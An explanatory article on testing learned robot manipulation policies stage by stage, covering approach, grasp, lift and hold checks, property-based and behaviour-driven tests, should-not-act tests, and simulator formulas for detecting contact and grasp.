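# Testing approach, grasp and lift separately in robot manipulation

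## What an end-to-end success rate leaves out

Many robots that grasp and move objects now run on programs that learned their movements from examples. Researchers mostly judge such a program by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call it the dominant metric in the field and complain that many papers report it without defining success. The success rate is easy to understand and compare, but it leaves out what happened during each attempt, including whether the arm went to the right object, whether the fingers closed on it, and whether they kept hold of it as the arm rose. Researchers can test each of these steps separately.

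### From instruction to verdict

A robot arm on a table has a mug and a bowl in front of it and is given the written instruction "pick up the mug". The arm ends in a parallel gripper, two flat fingers that slide towards each other. A learned program called a *policy* controls the arm and fingers. At each time step, it takes in camera images, the robot's joint and finger positions and usually the instruction, and outputs a small movement. In LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for a single arm, one camera films the scene and another is mounted on the wrist. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes each movement in LIBERO as seven numbers that set how the hand shifts, how it turns and what the fingers do.

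A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot control policy built on a model already trained on large amounts of images and text. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) limits the term to systems that take images and a written instruction and generate control commands directly, which excludes systems where a language model only chooses from a set of ready-made skills. An engineer can test the "grasp" routine in a skill-based system on its own, but a VLA produces the approach, grasp and lift in the same stream of control commands, so testers have to identify each step from the arm's behavior.

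One attempt at the task is an *episode*. It runs from the starting scene until the robot succeeds or reaches a time limit. On a real robot, a person watching often judges whether the attempt succeeded. Simulators usually use a *success checker*, a rule that reads the simulator's state and is mostly written by hand as code. The state is the full record of the simulated world at one instant, including where every object is, how far apart the fingers are, which bodies touch and how hard they press on each other. For the mug, the rule could be as short as "the mug is at least five centimetres above the table".

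Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, spell out how the verdict then comes about in a typical benchmark, that is, a fixed set of tasks and rules on which different teams run their policies. The benchmark ends the episode at the first state that the checker accepts and records a success. If no such state occurs before the time limit, it records a failure. Whatever the arm would have done a second later, such as letting the mug fall, never enters the count. (A checker can also be plainly wrong and pass an episode in which the robot did not do what the instruction asked.)

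### Two policies with the same score

Suppose two teams each train a policy on this task, run 100 episodes, and report 50 successes. The first policy, Slip, always moves to the mug and closes its fingers on it, but in half of the episodes the mug slides out before it leaves the table. The second, Stray, never loses its grip, but in half of the episodes it grasps the bowl instead of the mug.

| Invented policy | Went to the mug | Kept hold of what it gripped | Success rate |
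|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Stray | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |

An engineer who sees only the last column can't tell where to start. Slip probably needs work on the hand, such as softer pads, a firmer squeeze, or more training examples of the fingers closing. Those changes wouldn't help Stray, which already lifts the bowl securely. Stray needs training scenes in which several objects are within reach and the robot can tell which one to pick up only from the instruction. Such scenes would do little for Slip.

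Slip and Stray also carry different risks. Slip breaks dishes and spills their contents, but a person nearby can tell which object the arm is heading for, and the arm can try again if the mug survives. Stray smoothly handles objects that nobody asked it to touch. This is a nuisance with a bowl, but if the table held two medicine bottles, delivering the wrong one could be much worse than dropping one, because nothing about the motion would look wrong.

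Two policies with similar success rates can fail at different stages of a task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a two-armed robot pick up an energy bar and place it on a wooden tray, 20 times under each of two policies. One succeeded 13 times and the other 14, a difference far too small to rank them. The policy with 13 successes mostly failed at the grasp: in six of its seven failures, it either did not get hold of the bar or dropped it too early. The policy with 14 successes picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. The researchers note that users might well prefer one policy to the other if they knew how each failed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Binary Success* about finer tasks, such as putting a peg in a hole. They argue that two policies with the same success rate may need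 entirely different fixes, because a pass-or-fail score does not distinguish a misunderstood instruction from a misjudged position or a loss of control.

An end-to-end success rate also hides differences among a single policy's failures, because each one counts as zero. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) ran OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, 50 times on a LIBERO task that involves putting a chocolate pudding in a basket, and it succeeded 26 times. In one failure, the arm put a juice carton in the basket. In another, the pudding ended up in the basket but off to one side, 14.9 millimetres short of the checker's requirement.

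The success rate is still a useful measure. Someone who just wants mugs fetched cares about the total, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend further measurements alongside it. But the total is not enough for a researcher deciding what to fix or a buyer deciding where the robot may safely work.

### What makes a test behavioural

The two middle columns of the table above show the results of *behavioural tests*, which assess what the robot observably does under set conditions, without looking inside the model. The idea comes from software engineering, where it is also called black-box testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to programs that process language, partly because a single aggregate score makes it difficult to see where a model is failing and how to fix it. The paper's tests give a program chosen sentences and check the output, so they work just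 as well on a commercial product whose inner structure the tester cannot see.

A robot's inputs are the scene and the instruction, and its outputs are its movement and the effect on the objects. This definition allows reading the simulator's state, which describes the mug, the bowl and the fingers without revealing the policy's internals.

The tester fixes the conditions and the pass rule beforehand. For example, the tester puts a mug on the left and a bowl on the right, gives the instruction "pick up the mug", and passes the episode if the fingers touch the mug before any other object. The tester then swaps the mug and the bowl and runs the test again. A policy that passes the original version and fails the swapped one may just have learned to go left.

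Such rules refer to stages and events. A *stage* is a step of the task that the tester scores separately, such as approach, grasp or lift. An *event* is a change that a sensor or a line of code can detect at one moment, such as the first contact between a finger and the mug, or the loss of grip. Events mark where one stage stops and the next begins, and they have to be spelled out because the same stage name can mean different things. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026), which scores reach, stable grasp and task success separately to understand why a policy fails, counts a reach only if the robot touches the object. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, count a reach as soon as the hand comes within a set distance of the correct object. The reach rates in the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

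Knowing which stage failed narrows down the fault but doesn't fully explain it. Zhao and colleagues test policies in scenes with *distractors*, objects that the instruction does not ask for. They treat reaching a distractor as a failure to connect the words to the scene, and reaching the right object without lifting it as a failure of control. This is a sensible first reading, but the test shows only that Stray went to the bowl. Stray may have ignored the word "mug", or it may have mistaken the bowl for a mug.

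### Partial credit and failure labels

Partial-credit scoring also records more than pass or fail, but it differs from reporting each stage separately because it adds the points for progress into one number. In the picking tasks of Zhao and colleagues, for example, an episode earns half a point for reaching the right object and half a point for lifting it. Over 100 episodes Slip would score 75 points and Stray 50, so the score would distinguish two policies that tie on end-to-end success. But an invented third policy that goes to the bowl in a quarter of its episodes and never loses its grip would reach the mug 75 times, lift it 75 times and also score 75 points. It would tie with Slip, although it has the same fault as Stray. The separate reach and lift rates, which Zhao and colleagues do report, show this difference, but adding them together hides it.

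Published scores can also hide differences between failures. Mensah and Kress-Gazit looked at a bowl-stacking task whose benchmark awards 15 points for partial progress and 100 for full success. One policy failed six times and scored 15 each time. In one failure, the bowls were stacked correctly but the arms had not returned to their starting position. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

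A reported success rate can also be an average of partial-credit scores. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a robot 0.7 for turning several pages of a book when the task was to turn exactly one, and calls the average of such scores a success rate. The paper warns against reading this figure as a completion rate, but readers who skip to the results table will miss the warning.

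To assign failure labels, a person or a program sorts the failed episodes into categories. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) uses four categories, including "grasp instability" and "repetition loop", which means the robot keeps repeating a motion without making progress. Such labels are good at catching behaviour that nobody thought to write a test for, but they are coarse. "Grasp instability", for example, covers both a robot that never got hold of the object and one that held it and let it slip. The bigger limitation is that only failures get a label. If the arm knocks a mug into the air and the checker accepts the height, the episode counts as a success and no one looks at it again. A behavioural test applies to every episode, including the successful ones.

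### When nearly every episode succeeds

That last difference has become more important as scores have climbed. OpenVLA averages 76.5% on LIBERO in *PLaW-VLA*'s (2026) comparison, and at that level the total was still enough to distinguish policies. By mid-2026, the best reported results on LIBERO's four standard groups of tasks ranged from 98.8% to 100%, according to *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The policy in *NF-VLA* (2026) failed 33 of the 2,000 episodes in a full LIBERO run, where a lead of one percentage point is only 20 episodes. With so few failures left to label, most of what one could still learn about these policies is in how they succeed.

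There is also reason to doubt the successes. *LangForce* (2026), which itself reports LIBERO results, remarks that policies are trained and tested in highly similar environments. This similarity encourages *shortcuts*, which are ways of scoring well on a test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which made the term common in machine learning, describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

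Jiang and colleagues use the analogy of a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test is no evidence that someone can drive, although many who pass may drive well.

A policy could learn to move to the place where the mug usually stands, close the fingers and raise the arm without responding to the mug. Testing the stages separately would not reveal this while the mug stays in its usual place, because the approach, grasp and lift would all pass. The tester also needs to change the conditions, by moving the mug a hand's width to the side, leaving everything else the same, and checking where the fingers close.

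## Turning an instruction into separate checks

A tester can write the checks for "pick up the mug" in ordinary sentences before anyone programs them. The tester starts with what the instruction requires, which here is that the robot ends up holding the mug clear of the table. The tester then works out which physical facts must be true at each stage and lists what must not happen along the way. Listing the prohibitions takes some thought because people rarely mention them, even simple ones such as not moving a nearby bowl.

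| When | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Before the arm moves | The mug is on the table and within reach |
| Approach | The fingers touch the mug before any other object |
| Grasp | The robot is holding the mug |
| Lift | The mug is off the table, and only the robot supports it |
| End of the episode | The robot is still holding the mug |
| Throughout | The bowl stays in place, and the arm does not hit the table |

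If the mug was out of reach from the start, the tester learns nothing about the policy and should repeat the episode with the mug within reach.

The lift has two conditions because height alone is not enough. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has AI models write such checks, with one model proposing a check and others criticising it. In one example, the proposed check for "pick up" measured only the object's height. The critic flagged that the arm might have knocked the object upwards without holding it, or that the object might be slightly raised but still resting on its support. The finished check also required contact between the object and the gripper.

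The list should also leave the order open where it doesn't matter. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", Valle and colleagues let the robot open the fridge and pick up the bottle in either order. It must do both before it puts the bottle inside, and it closes the fridge last.

### Five properties of a pick

*Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation* (Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2021) describes checks of this kind for the Toyota Human Support Robot, a mobile household robot. The robot ran separately programmed actions, such as "move to" and "pick object", but most of the checks concern the objects and would also work for a single learned policy.

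They borrowed *property-based testing* from software engineering. In an ordinary software test, a programmer picks one input and writes down the expected result. In property-based testing, the programmer instead states what must be true for every input in some range, and a generator produces many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. For a robot, the inputs are scenes. Sohail and colleagues give the pick action five properties:

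- *Close object*: there are objects near the robot before the action starts.
- *Object grasped*: the pick action reports that it has finished.
- *No grasp collisions*: every object except the target is in the same position before and after.
- *Moved object*: the target's position has changed.
- *Object in gripper*: the target is in the robot's hand at the end.

"Object in gripper" comes closest to what "pick up" means. "Moved object" is much weaker, since a glass the arm knocked over has also moved. "Object grasped" is a misleading name, because the check relies on the robot's own report of completion. The pick program could go through all its movements and report that it had finished with nothing in the hand. The report is useful for noticing that the software got stuck, but it isn't evidence of a grasp. A policy that outputs only movements doesn't produce such a report, and its command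 to close the fingers wouldn't be evidence of a grasp either.

Checking several properties can show where a pick went wrong. Sohail and colleagues give the example of a cup that should be higher than where it stood, off the table, and in the robot's hand. If only the last is false, they conclude that the robot picked up the cup and then dropped it on the floor. This works only if the test measures the height before the fall, because a cup on the floor is lower than where it stood. Each check should therefore specify when its condition is measured.

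A random generator creates the scenes from a configuration file, where the tester specifies the actions to test, the number of runs, and the available rooms, objects, surfaces and floor obstacles. The generator chooses from these lists and places the objects in random positions and orientations without overlap. It also passes its choices to the properties, so nobody has to rewrite the property "object in gripper" when a bottle replaces a glass.

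Sohail and colleagues first ran the pick action 15 times with a glass on a small coffee table, and only a few runs satisfied all the properties. In most of the failures, the approaching arm moved the glass or knocked it over, which suggests working on the approach path before the grip.

The researchers then ran a longer task 15 times, in which the robot drove to a table, detected an object, picked it up and put it down elsewhere on the same table. Most runs failed because messages between software components were lost, which the researchers blame on a laptop too weak for the simulation. They present the results as a trial of the testing method rather than of the robot. Their charts show lost messages separately from broken properties. This practice is worth copying because otherwise a software fault looks like a missed grasp.

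### Averages can hide a dropped object

Sohail and colleagues use two scoring rules, and they give very different pictures of the same runs. The first is a short algorithm that performs an action, goes through its properties one by one, and returns a failure as soon as one of them is false. The action passes only if every property holds. The second rule takes averages at three levels:

- action score = properties that held ÷ properties tested
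- run score = sum of the action scores ÷ number of actions
- overall score = sum of the run scores ÷ number of runs

The longer task had an overall score of 0.37, but none of the 15 runs satisfied every property, so under the strict rule the robot never completed the task correctly. The best run scored 0.94 and missed one of the properties for placing the object. Two runs scored 0.5 even though the pick and place actions both scored zero, because the robot had driven to the table and detected its surface without fault. The pick action alone averaged 0.21 over the 15 runs, and only one run satisfied all five pick properties.

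Suppose the robot lifts a glass and drops it, but the other four properties of the pick hold. The pick action still scores 0.8, and because it is one of four actions, the failed "object in gripper" property lowers the run score by only 0.05. Nudging a neighbouring cup would lower it by the same amount, because the average weights all five properties equally even though holding the object is the purpose of the pick.

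The strict rule avoids this but has other drawbacks. It stops at the first broken property, so the tester sees only one failure, and which one depends on the order of the list. It also fails a robot that picks up the glass perfectly but moves a spoon by a centimetre. A better approach is to evaluate every property, store the results, and fail the episode only if an essential property is false. The tester then has to decide which properties are essential.

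### Given, When, Then

Nguyen, Wrede and Hochgeschwender (2025), in *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems*, write their checks in a form from *behaviour-driven development*, a software practice in which people describe the expected behaviour in structured sentences that a computer can also run as tests. "Given" introduces the starting conditions, "When" the action, and "Then" the expected result. Their pick scenario, slightly reworded, goes like this:

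- **Given** the screw is at the workspace,
- **When** the robot picks the screw,
- **Then** the robot is holding the screw, and it does not collide with the workspace.

These three lines cover the starting scene, the outcome and a prohibition, and a customer could read and correct them. For a VLA, the "When" line should be "when the robot receives the instruction to pick up the screw", because the test is meant to find out whether the robot then picks it up.

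The usual form doesn't specify when a statement has to be true, so Nguyen and colleagues attach a time to each one. The robot must be holding the object after the pick ends and also just before the placing starts. Checking at both times lets the test detect the dropped cup. The robot must also avoid collisions from the start of the pick to the end of the placing.

The researchers tried their method on the pick-and-place routine that comes with Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. They used two robot arms, a Panda with a two-finger gripper and a UR10 with a suction cup. Seven objects and two bins gave 14 scenarios. They ran each scenario ten times for every combination of robot, object spacing (normal or dense) and bin height (three settings), which made 140 runs per combination. In total, 427 runs passed with the Panda and 329 with the UR10.

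The Panda arm had more trouble when the objects were close together, mostly because its fingers slipped on the surfaces while grasping. Some of its passing runs were also rough, with peak hand speeds far above the usual half a metre per second. The UR10 arm failed more often with taller bins, usually on the collision check. The researchers traced this to the routine, which carries every object at a fixed height of 0.3 metres, so an object hanging below the suction cup could hit the bin. Neither the code comments nor the tutorial explains this height setting.

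However, the scenario they ran was less detailed than the pick scenario above. It checked where the object was before and after, and whether the bin had moved, but not whether the robot was ever holding the object. In one failed run, the Panda's gripper pushed a cube away before grasping it, and the test output shows only that the cube is not in the bin. The output would be the same if the robot had dropped the cube halfway. The researchers also wrote the code for each sentence by hand. They implemented "does not collide", for example, as a limit on how far the bin may shift, so a light knock still passes.

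### Four kinds of test

The checks so far use one scene and one instruction. To find out what a policy responds to, the tester also has to vary both. CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues devised for testing language programs, includes three types of test that carry over well to robots.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples aimed at one behaviour. For example, a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative should not class "The food is not poor" as negative. For a robot, the basic case could be picking up a mug that sits alone on an empty table. If the policy can't do that, we can learn little from its failure in a crowded scene.

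An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the result. Replacing one place name with another in a complaint about an airline should not change the program's output. A robot should still pick up the mug if the instruction is "grab the mug", the light is a little dimmer, or there is a spoon at the far end of the table.

In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change that should shift the result in a known direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a message, the program should not rate it as more positive. If the tester moves the mug ten centimetres to the left, the robot's fingers should close ten centimetres further left. If the tester changes "mug" to "bowl" in the instruction, the arm should go to the bowl.

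Ribeiro and colleagues also have some evidence that testers find more bugs when they plan their tests from a list. They gave 18 people two hours to test a language program. Those who received a list of abilities to test wrote 10.2 tests on average and found 5.5 bugs that they considered worth investigating, compared with 5.8 tests and 2.2 such bugs for those who worked without guidance. The groups were small and tested software rather than a robot, but it seems plausible that someone testing a robot without a list would also keep returning to the same few ideas.

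A tester can compare two runs without knowing the correct movement in advance. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons on five VLAs in simulation in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*. They took 1,864 episodes that the success checker had passed and repeated each one five times, with one change each time: a synonym for the verb, an extra object, different lighting, a new target position, or a "don't" in the instruction. They then measured how far the hand's path differed from the original path. Of the 9,320 new runs, the comparisons, at a tolerance of 20 centimetres, flagged 1,991 that the success checker passed and missed 1,776 that it failed. The extra object, which should have made no difference, was among the changes that most often exposed a problem.

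These counts depend heavily on the tolerance. At ten centimetres, the comparisons alone flagged 3,527 runs. The researchers set the tolerances from the spread of distances in their preliminary results, and 20 centimetres was about the median, so many violations were to be expected. A path can differ by 20 centimetres and still end in a clean grasp. Under their rule for "don't pick the apple", a robot passes if it picks the apple by a sufficiently different route. For tests of separate stages, it makes more sense to compare the results of the checks, such as whether the fingers still touched the mug first and whether the robot still held it at the end.

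### When the robot should not act

A robot also needs a type of test beyond CheckList's three, for cases where it should leave things alone. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists several types of instruction that call for this. For a pick, they include requests for a mug when there is none, for "the mug" when there are three identical ones, for "the nicest mug", and for a mug that is glued to the table. The list also includes requests that need a sense the robot lacks, such as finding the warmest mug with only a camera, and requests that are already satisfied.

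A robot shouldn't pass just because the mug stays on the table, since a clumsy robot that tried to lift it and failed would pass too. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses 1,413 faulty versions of LIBERO tasks, in which the instruction contradicted itself, named a missing object, described a false position or demanded something physically impossible. OpenVLA completed the original task in 22.5% of these episodes, compared with 78.7% when the instructions were valid. But its hand still moved about three quarters as far toward the original object, on average, as in the matching valid episodes, so the lower completion rate alone would overstate its restraint.

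Hou and colleagues then looked only at cases where a policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the faulty one. For the eight VLAs they tested, the hand still approached the object, on average 59% to 74% as far as it did with the valid instruction. The researchers call this pattern *failed persistence*, though they say it does not describe every failure. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that when the salad dressing was gone from the scene, the policy still made the grasping motion where it usually stands. A should-not-act test therefore needs to check the arm's behaviour, for instance that the hand never approaches an object and the fingers never try to grasp.

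A should-not-act test also has to be paired with the basic case, since a policy that never moves would always pass it. Hou and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they added a reminder to check whether the task made sense. The reminder mostly made π0-FAST, another VLA, worse at everything, lowering completion of the faulty tasks by 20.8 percentage points and success on the valid ones by 38.8 points.

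The right response isn't always obvious. If someone asks for the mug to the left of the plate and the only mug is on the right, many people would want the robot to bring it anyway. The tester should settle such cases before the first run.

### Which stages are required

The main objection to testing stages is that the tester may prescribe one way of doing the task. "Pick up the block" requires the robot to hold the block, but a robot can follow "move the block to the pad" by pushing the block across the table with closed fingers. A test that required a grasp and a lift would fail that robot, even though pushing may be the better method if the block is too wide for the gripper.

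*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011), a paper on automated planning, defines a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves a task. The stages of an instruction can be classified in a similar way. A stage is *required* if every acceptable way of carrying out the instruction includes it, and *diagnostic* if at least one acceptable way leaves it out. To decide which it is, the tester tries to describe a route that skips the stage and that the person giving the instruction would accept. If such a route exists, the stage is diagnostic. Failing a required stage fails the episode. The tester also records the result of each diagnostic stage, but it doesn't change the verdict.

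For "move the block to the pad", the block's arrival on the pad is required, and the grasp and lift are diagnostic. They are still worth recording because they show whether the policy lifted the block or pushed it. If it pushed the block in 40 of 100 successful episodes, those 40 are little evidence of how it would manage with the pad on a shelf. The lift would be required in that scene, because the robot can't get the block up to the pad by pushing it along the table. Which checks are required therefore depends on the scene and the robot as well as the wording.

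The result also depends on how the tester words the check. "The fingers close around the mug" would fail the UR10, which has no fingers, and a gripper that lifts the mug by hooking one finger through the handle. "Only the robot supports the mug" would accept both. The approach check in the table at the start of this section has a similar weakness. It works when the mug and the bowl stand well apart, but if the bowl blocks the way, the robot may have to move it first. The tester would then make first contact a diagnostic check and relax the rule that the bowl must stay in place.

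The rule is not useful for impossible instructions. If no plan can solve a task, every fact counts as a landmark, because there is no plan that could do without it. Such instructions belong with the should-not-act tests from the start.

This sorting matters when stage checks and success checkers disagree. In *MANGO*, Valle and colleagues compared their generated stage checks with the benchmarks' own checkers, which test only the final state. On ten longer LIBERO tasks, the verdicts agreed in 782 of 790 evaluations, and in the other eight the stage checks failed a run that the benchmark had passed. On one task for a simulated humanoid robot, the stage checks failed half of the 36 evaluations that the benchmark's checker passed. The researchers count these disagreements as errors by the stage checks because they use the benchmark's verdict as the reference. That may be right if the robot found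 another acceptable route, but it could also have succeeded by luck.

Valle and colleagues describe a case of such luck from earlier work. The robot had to put an object in a cabinet and close the door, but it dropped the object just outside, and the closing door pushed it in. A tester can fail this episode by adding "the robot drops the object" to the list of things that must not happen. This is more accurate than making "the robot places the object inside" a required stage, which would also fail a robot that deliberately slides the object in.

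## Detecting contact, grasp and lift in simulation

In simulation, a tester can turn the written checks into formulas over the simulator's state. For picking up a mug, these quantities are enough:

- *d* is the distance between the mug's centre and the point midway between the fingertips.
- *F₁* and *F₂* are the sizes of the forces that the two fingers exert on the mug.
- *θ* is the angle between the directions of those two forces.
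- *S* is the force on the mug from the table or anything else except the robot.
- *z* is how far the mug's lowest point has risen since the start.

| Check | Formula | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | d < r | r = 12 cm |
| Contact | F₁ + F₂ > f | f = 0.1 N |
| Grasp | F₁ > f and F₂ > f and θ > a | a = 120° |
| Raised | z > h and S = 0 | h = 6 cm |
| Lift | Grasp and Raised at the same time step | |
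| Hold | Lift at every time step for a time T | T = 1 s |

*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two values and the 6 centimetres in its simulated tests of whether two-armed robots follow instructions. The 120 degrees and the one second are illustrative. None of the formulas uses the *gripper command*, the policy's output that controls the fingers.

### Approach and contact

A radius around the mug is a weak check on its own. If the bowl stands ten centimetres from the mug, a hand reaching for the bowl also comes within 12 centimetres of the mug. Li and colleagues therefore add three conditions. The hand must be at least two centimetres closer to this object than to any alternative, it must have moved at least three centimetres towards it since the start, and this must last for 0.2 seconds. The last condition rules out a hand swinging past the mug on its way to something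 else. The radius also has to suit the object. With a wide cooking pot, the fingers can be on the rim while the centre is still 15 centimetres away, so measuring the distance to the pot's surface works better.

The simplest rule counts any nonzero force between the gripper and the mug as contact. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 newtons, about the weight of ten grams. To calculate the force, they add up the sizes of the *impulses*, the small pushes that the simulator applies at each point where two bodies touch, and divide by the length of the time step. With a four-millisecond step, 0.1 newtons corresponds to a total impulse of 0.0004 newton-seconds.

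The exact limit made little difference in their tests. When they rescored the same recordings with a limit of one newton, the number of correct first touches changed by at most 3 in 35 episodes for each robot system. But the limit can change how an individual episode is scored. In one successful episode, the gripper touched the wrong bottle with about 0.3 newtons before it took hold of the right one with more than one newton. At the lower limit, this counts as choosing the wrong bottle first.

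A first touch may also be an accident. In 21 successful episodes, the robot touched a wrong object first, and in 15 of them that object moved less than five centimetres. Li and colleagues therefore also record *commitment*, the first candidate object that moves at least five centimetres. This measure ignores light knocks but works only for tasks that involve moving something. One of their tasks was to press a bell, and the robot succeeded in 26 of 35 episodes without the simulator recording any force on the bell. The success checker only required the gripper to be close enough to the right spot.

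### Grasp

When two fingers pinch a mug, they press on it from opposite sides. When closed fingers push the mug across the table, both press in the same direction, and when the mug rests on top of them, both press upwards. The angle between the forces therefore distinguishes a pinch from a push or a scoop, even though both fingers touch the mug in all three cases.

The angle between the two finger forces is less than 180 degrees even in a good grip, because the fingers also carry the mug's weight through friction. Suppose the mug weighs 3 newtons and each finger squeezes it with 5 newtons. Each finger also pulls upwards with 1.5 newtons, which tilts its force by about 17 degrees and reduces the angle to about 147 degrees. A minimum of 170 degrees would reject this grip, while a minimum of 120 degrees would accept it and leave some room for a heavier mug or a softer squeeze.

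The tester should read the force on each finger separately. If the code adds the two forces as vectors, their sideways parts cancel, and a firm grip on this mug gives a total of three newtons, the same as if the mug were resting on the hand.

Li and colleagues detect a grasp without the angle. Both fingers of one gripper must touch the object and must have closed by at least a tenth of their full opening, and both conditions must hold for at least three samples in a row. The object must also move at least two centimetres with the gripper. If there is no grasp but the object moves five centimetres or more, they call it a *push*, and if it moves less, a *brush*. They used these classes to measure how often robots gripped objects that nobody had asked for. The share of episodes with such a grasp stayed between 58% and 63% when they varied the thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on one particular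 choice of thresholds. Because the rule requires movement, it misses cases where a robot grips an object firmly but never moves it.

These checks require a simulator that simulates grasping. *ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that several benchmarks use an "abstract grasp" instead. For example, Habitat 2.0, a simulator for household robots, can move the closest object within 15 centimetres of the gripper straight into it. A grasp check there would show only that the hand had approached to within 15 centimetres of the object.

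### Lift and hold

The formula for *z* uses the mug's lowest point because an object's centre can rise while the object stays on the table. A bottle 20 centimetres tall and six centimetres wide has its centre three centimetres above the table when it lies on its side and ten centimetres when it stands. Tipping it upright raises the centre by seven centimetres, enough to pass a six-centimetre lift check that uses the centre.

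A task's name is a poor guide to what its checker requires. ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes one called LiftPegUpright, in which the robot has to stand up a peg lying on a table. The success conditions cover only the peg's angle and height, so a robot could pass by tipping the peg up with one finger. In the PickCube task, according to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the cube must be within 2.5 centimetres of a goal point and the robot must be still, but it doesn't have to be grasping the cube. High goals usually require a grasp anyway, because the robot has to keep the cube in the air. But the goal's height varies from 0 to 30 centimetres, and the robot can get the cube close enough to the lowest goals by pushing it along the table. The grasp task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.digital_twins.so100_arm.grasp_cube*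 is stricter. The robot must lift the cube, have it in its grasp, and return to a resting position above the table.

In another set of cube tasks, the Max Planck Society's *Details of the Tasks (Phase 3)* separates pushing from lifting by difficulty level. At the first level, the goals are on the table, and the robot can solve the task by pushing the cube. At the second, the goal is in the air, so the robot must lift the cube.

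Li and colleagues also have separate rules for moving and lifting. Their movement rule has several parts:

- The target must end up more than five centimetres from where it started, and it must have moved further than any distractor.
- The target must be the first object to pass five centimetres. If two objects pass at the same time step, the one that moved further counts as first.
- Objects that the instruction uses only as landmarks, such as the bowl in "the mug next to the bowl", must stay within five centimetres of their starting positions.

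A robot can meet this rule by pushing the object. The lifting rule requires six centimetres of clearance, contact with the gripper, and further conditions that check it is the right object. Requiring contact is a weaker test than the grasp formula above, because a mug balanced on closed fingers also touches the gripper.

Two of the scenes use looser success rules. In one, the robot must pick up one of two bottles, and it passes if the right bottle moves further than the wrong one. A robot with two arms can therefore pass by picking up both. In 119 of the 574 successful episodes, the wrong bottle also moved at least five centimetres. Counting those episodes as failures lowers the success rate from 47.8% to 37.9%.

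The hold check adds a duration, but height and duration together don't prove that the robot is holding anything. If the robot throws a mug to a height of 11 centimetres, the mug stays above the six-centimetre line for about 0.2 seconds, because it takes about a tenth of a second to rise the last five centimetres and as long to fall back. The hold formula therefore requires a grasp at every time step. Li and colleagues count a hold as stable when, for 0.2 seconds, both fingers press on the object and it has risen by two centimetres. That is long enough to rule out a flicker in the readings, but a mug that slides out of the hand after half a second would pass. Even one second is probably too short for a mug full of coffee.

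### Six attempts at the mug

The table below applies the formulas to six invented recordings, called *traces*. A check passes if its formula was true at any point in the episode.

| Trace | Approach | Contact | Grasp | Raised | Lift | Hold | First failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean pick:** grips the mug, raises it 15 cm and keeps it there | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
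| **Wrong object:** does the same with the bowl | no | no | no | no | no | no | Approach |
| **Scoop:** gets its closed fingers under the mug and raises it | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | Grasp |
| **Push:** squeezes the mug and slides it along the table | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | Raised |
| **Brief toss:** grips the mug, jerks it up and lets go at 3 cm, and the mug flies to 10 cm | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | Lift |
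| **Grasp then slip:** raises the mug 10 cm, and it slides out after half a second | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | Hold |

The hold check alone would reject all five bad traces, but it would not show how they differ. A checker that tests only whether the mug was six centimetres up and off the table would pass four of the six traces, including the toss and the slip.

The lift formula requires a grasp and a height gain at the same time step. In the toss, the robot gripped the mug and the mug reached ten centimetres, but only after the hand had let go. Code that checked for each condition at any time step would wrongly record a lift.

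The push fails only at "Raised" because the fingers squeeze the mug as they slide it. If the fingers were closed and pushed the mug from behind, the trace would also fail at "Grasp".

Some people would accept the scoop as picking up the mug. If the tester does too, the grasp is a diagnostic stage, and the tester can replace it with contact in the lift formula. The mug must then be raised and touching only the robot.

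The "wrong object" row is the least informative, since a robot that never moved would produce the same six results. The tester should therefore calculate every formula for the bowl as well as the mug. The bowl's row would then have six passes, showing that the robot handled the bowl instead.

### Event lists

A row of passes and failures doesn't show the order in which things happened, or whether the robot needed a second try. Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, keep this information by recording a list of events for each episode. Their simulated robot, a Fetch, has one arm on a wheeled base and handles household objects in furnished apartments. At each time step, the code compares the current state with the previous one and adds an event to the list if one of these changes has occurred:

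- **Contact:** the force between the gripper and the target object goes from zero to nonzero.
- **Grasped:** the simulator's grasp check goes from false to true.
- **Dropped:** the grasp check goes from true to false.
- **Success:** the success condition for the pick becomes true.
- **Excessive collisions:** the total collision force on the robot since the start of the episode passes 5,000 newtons.

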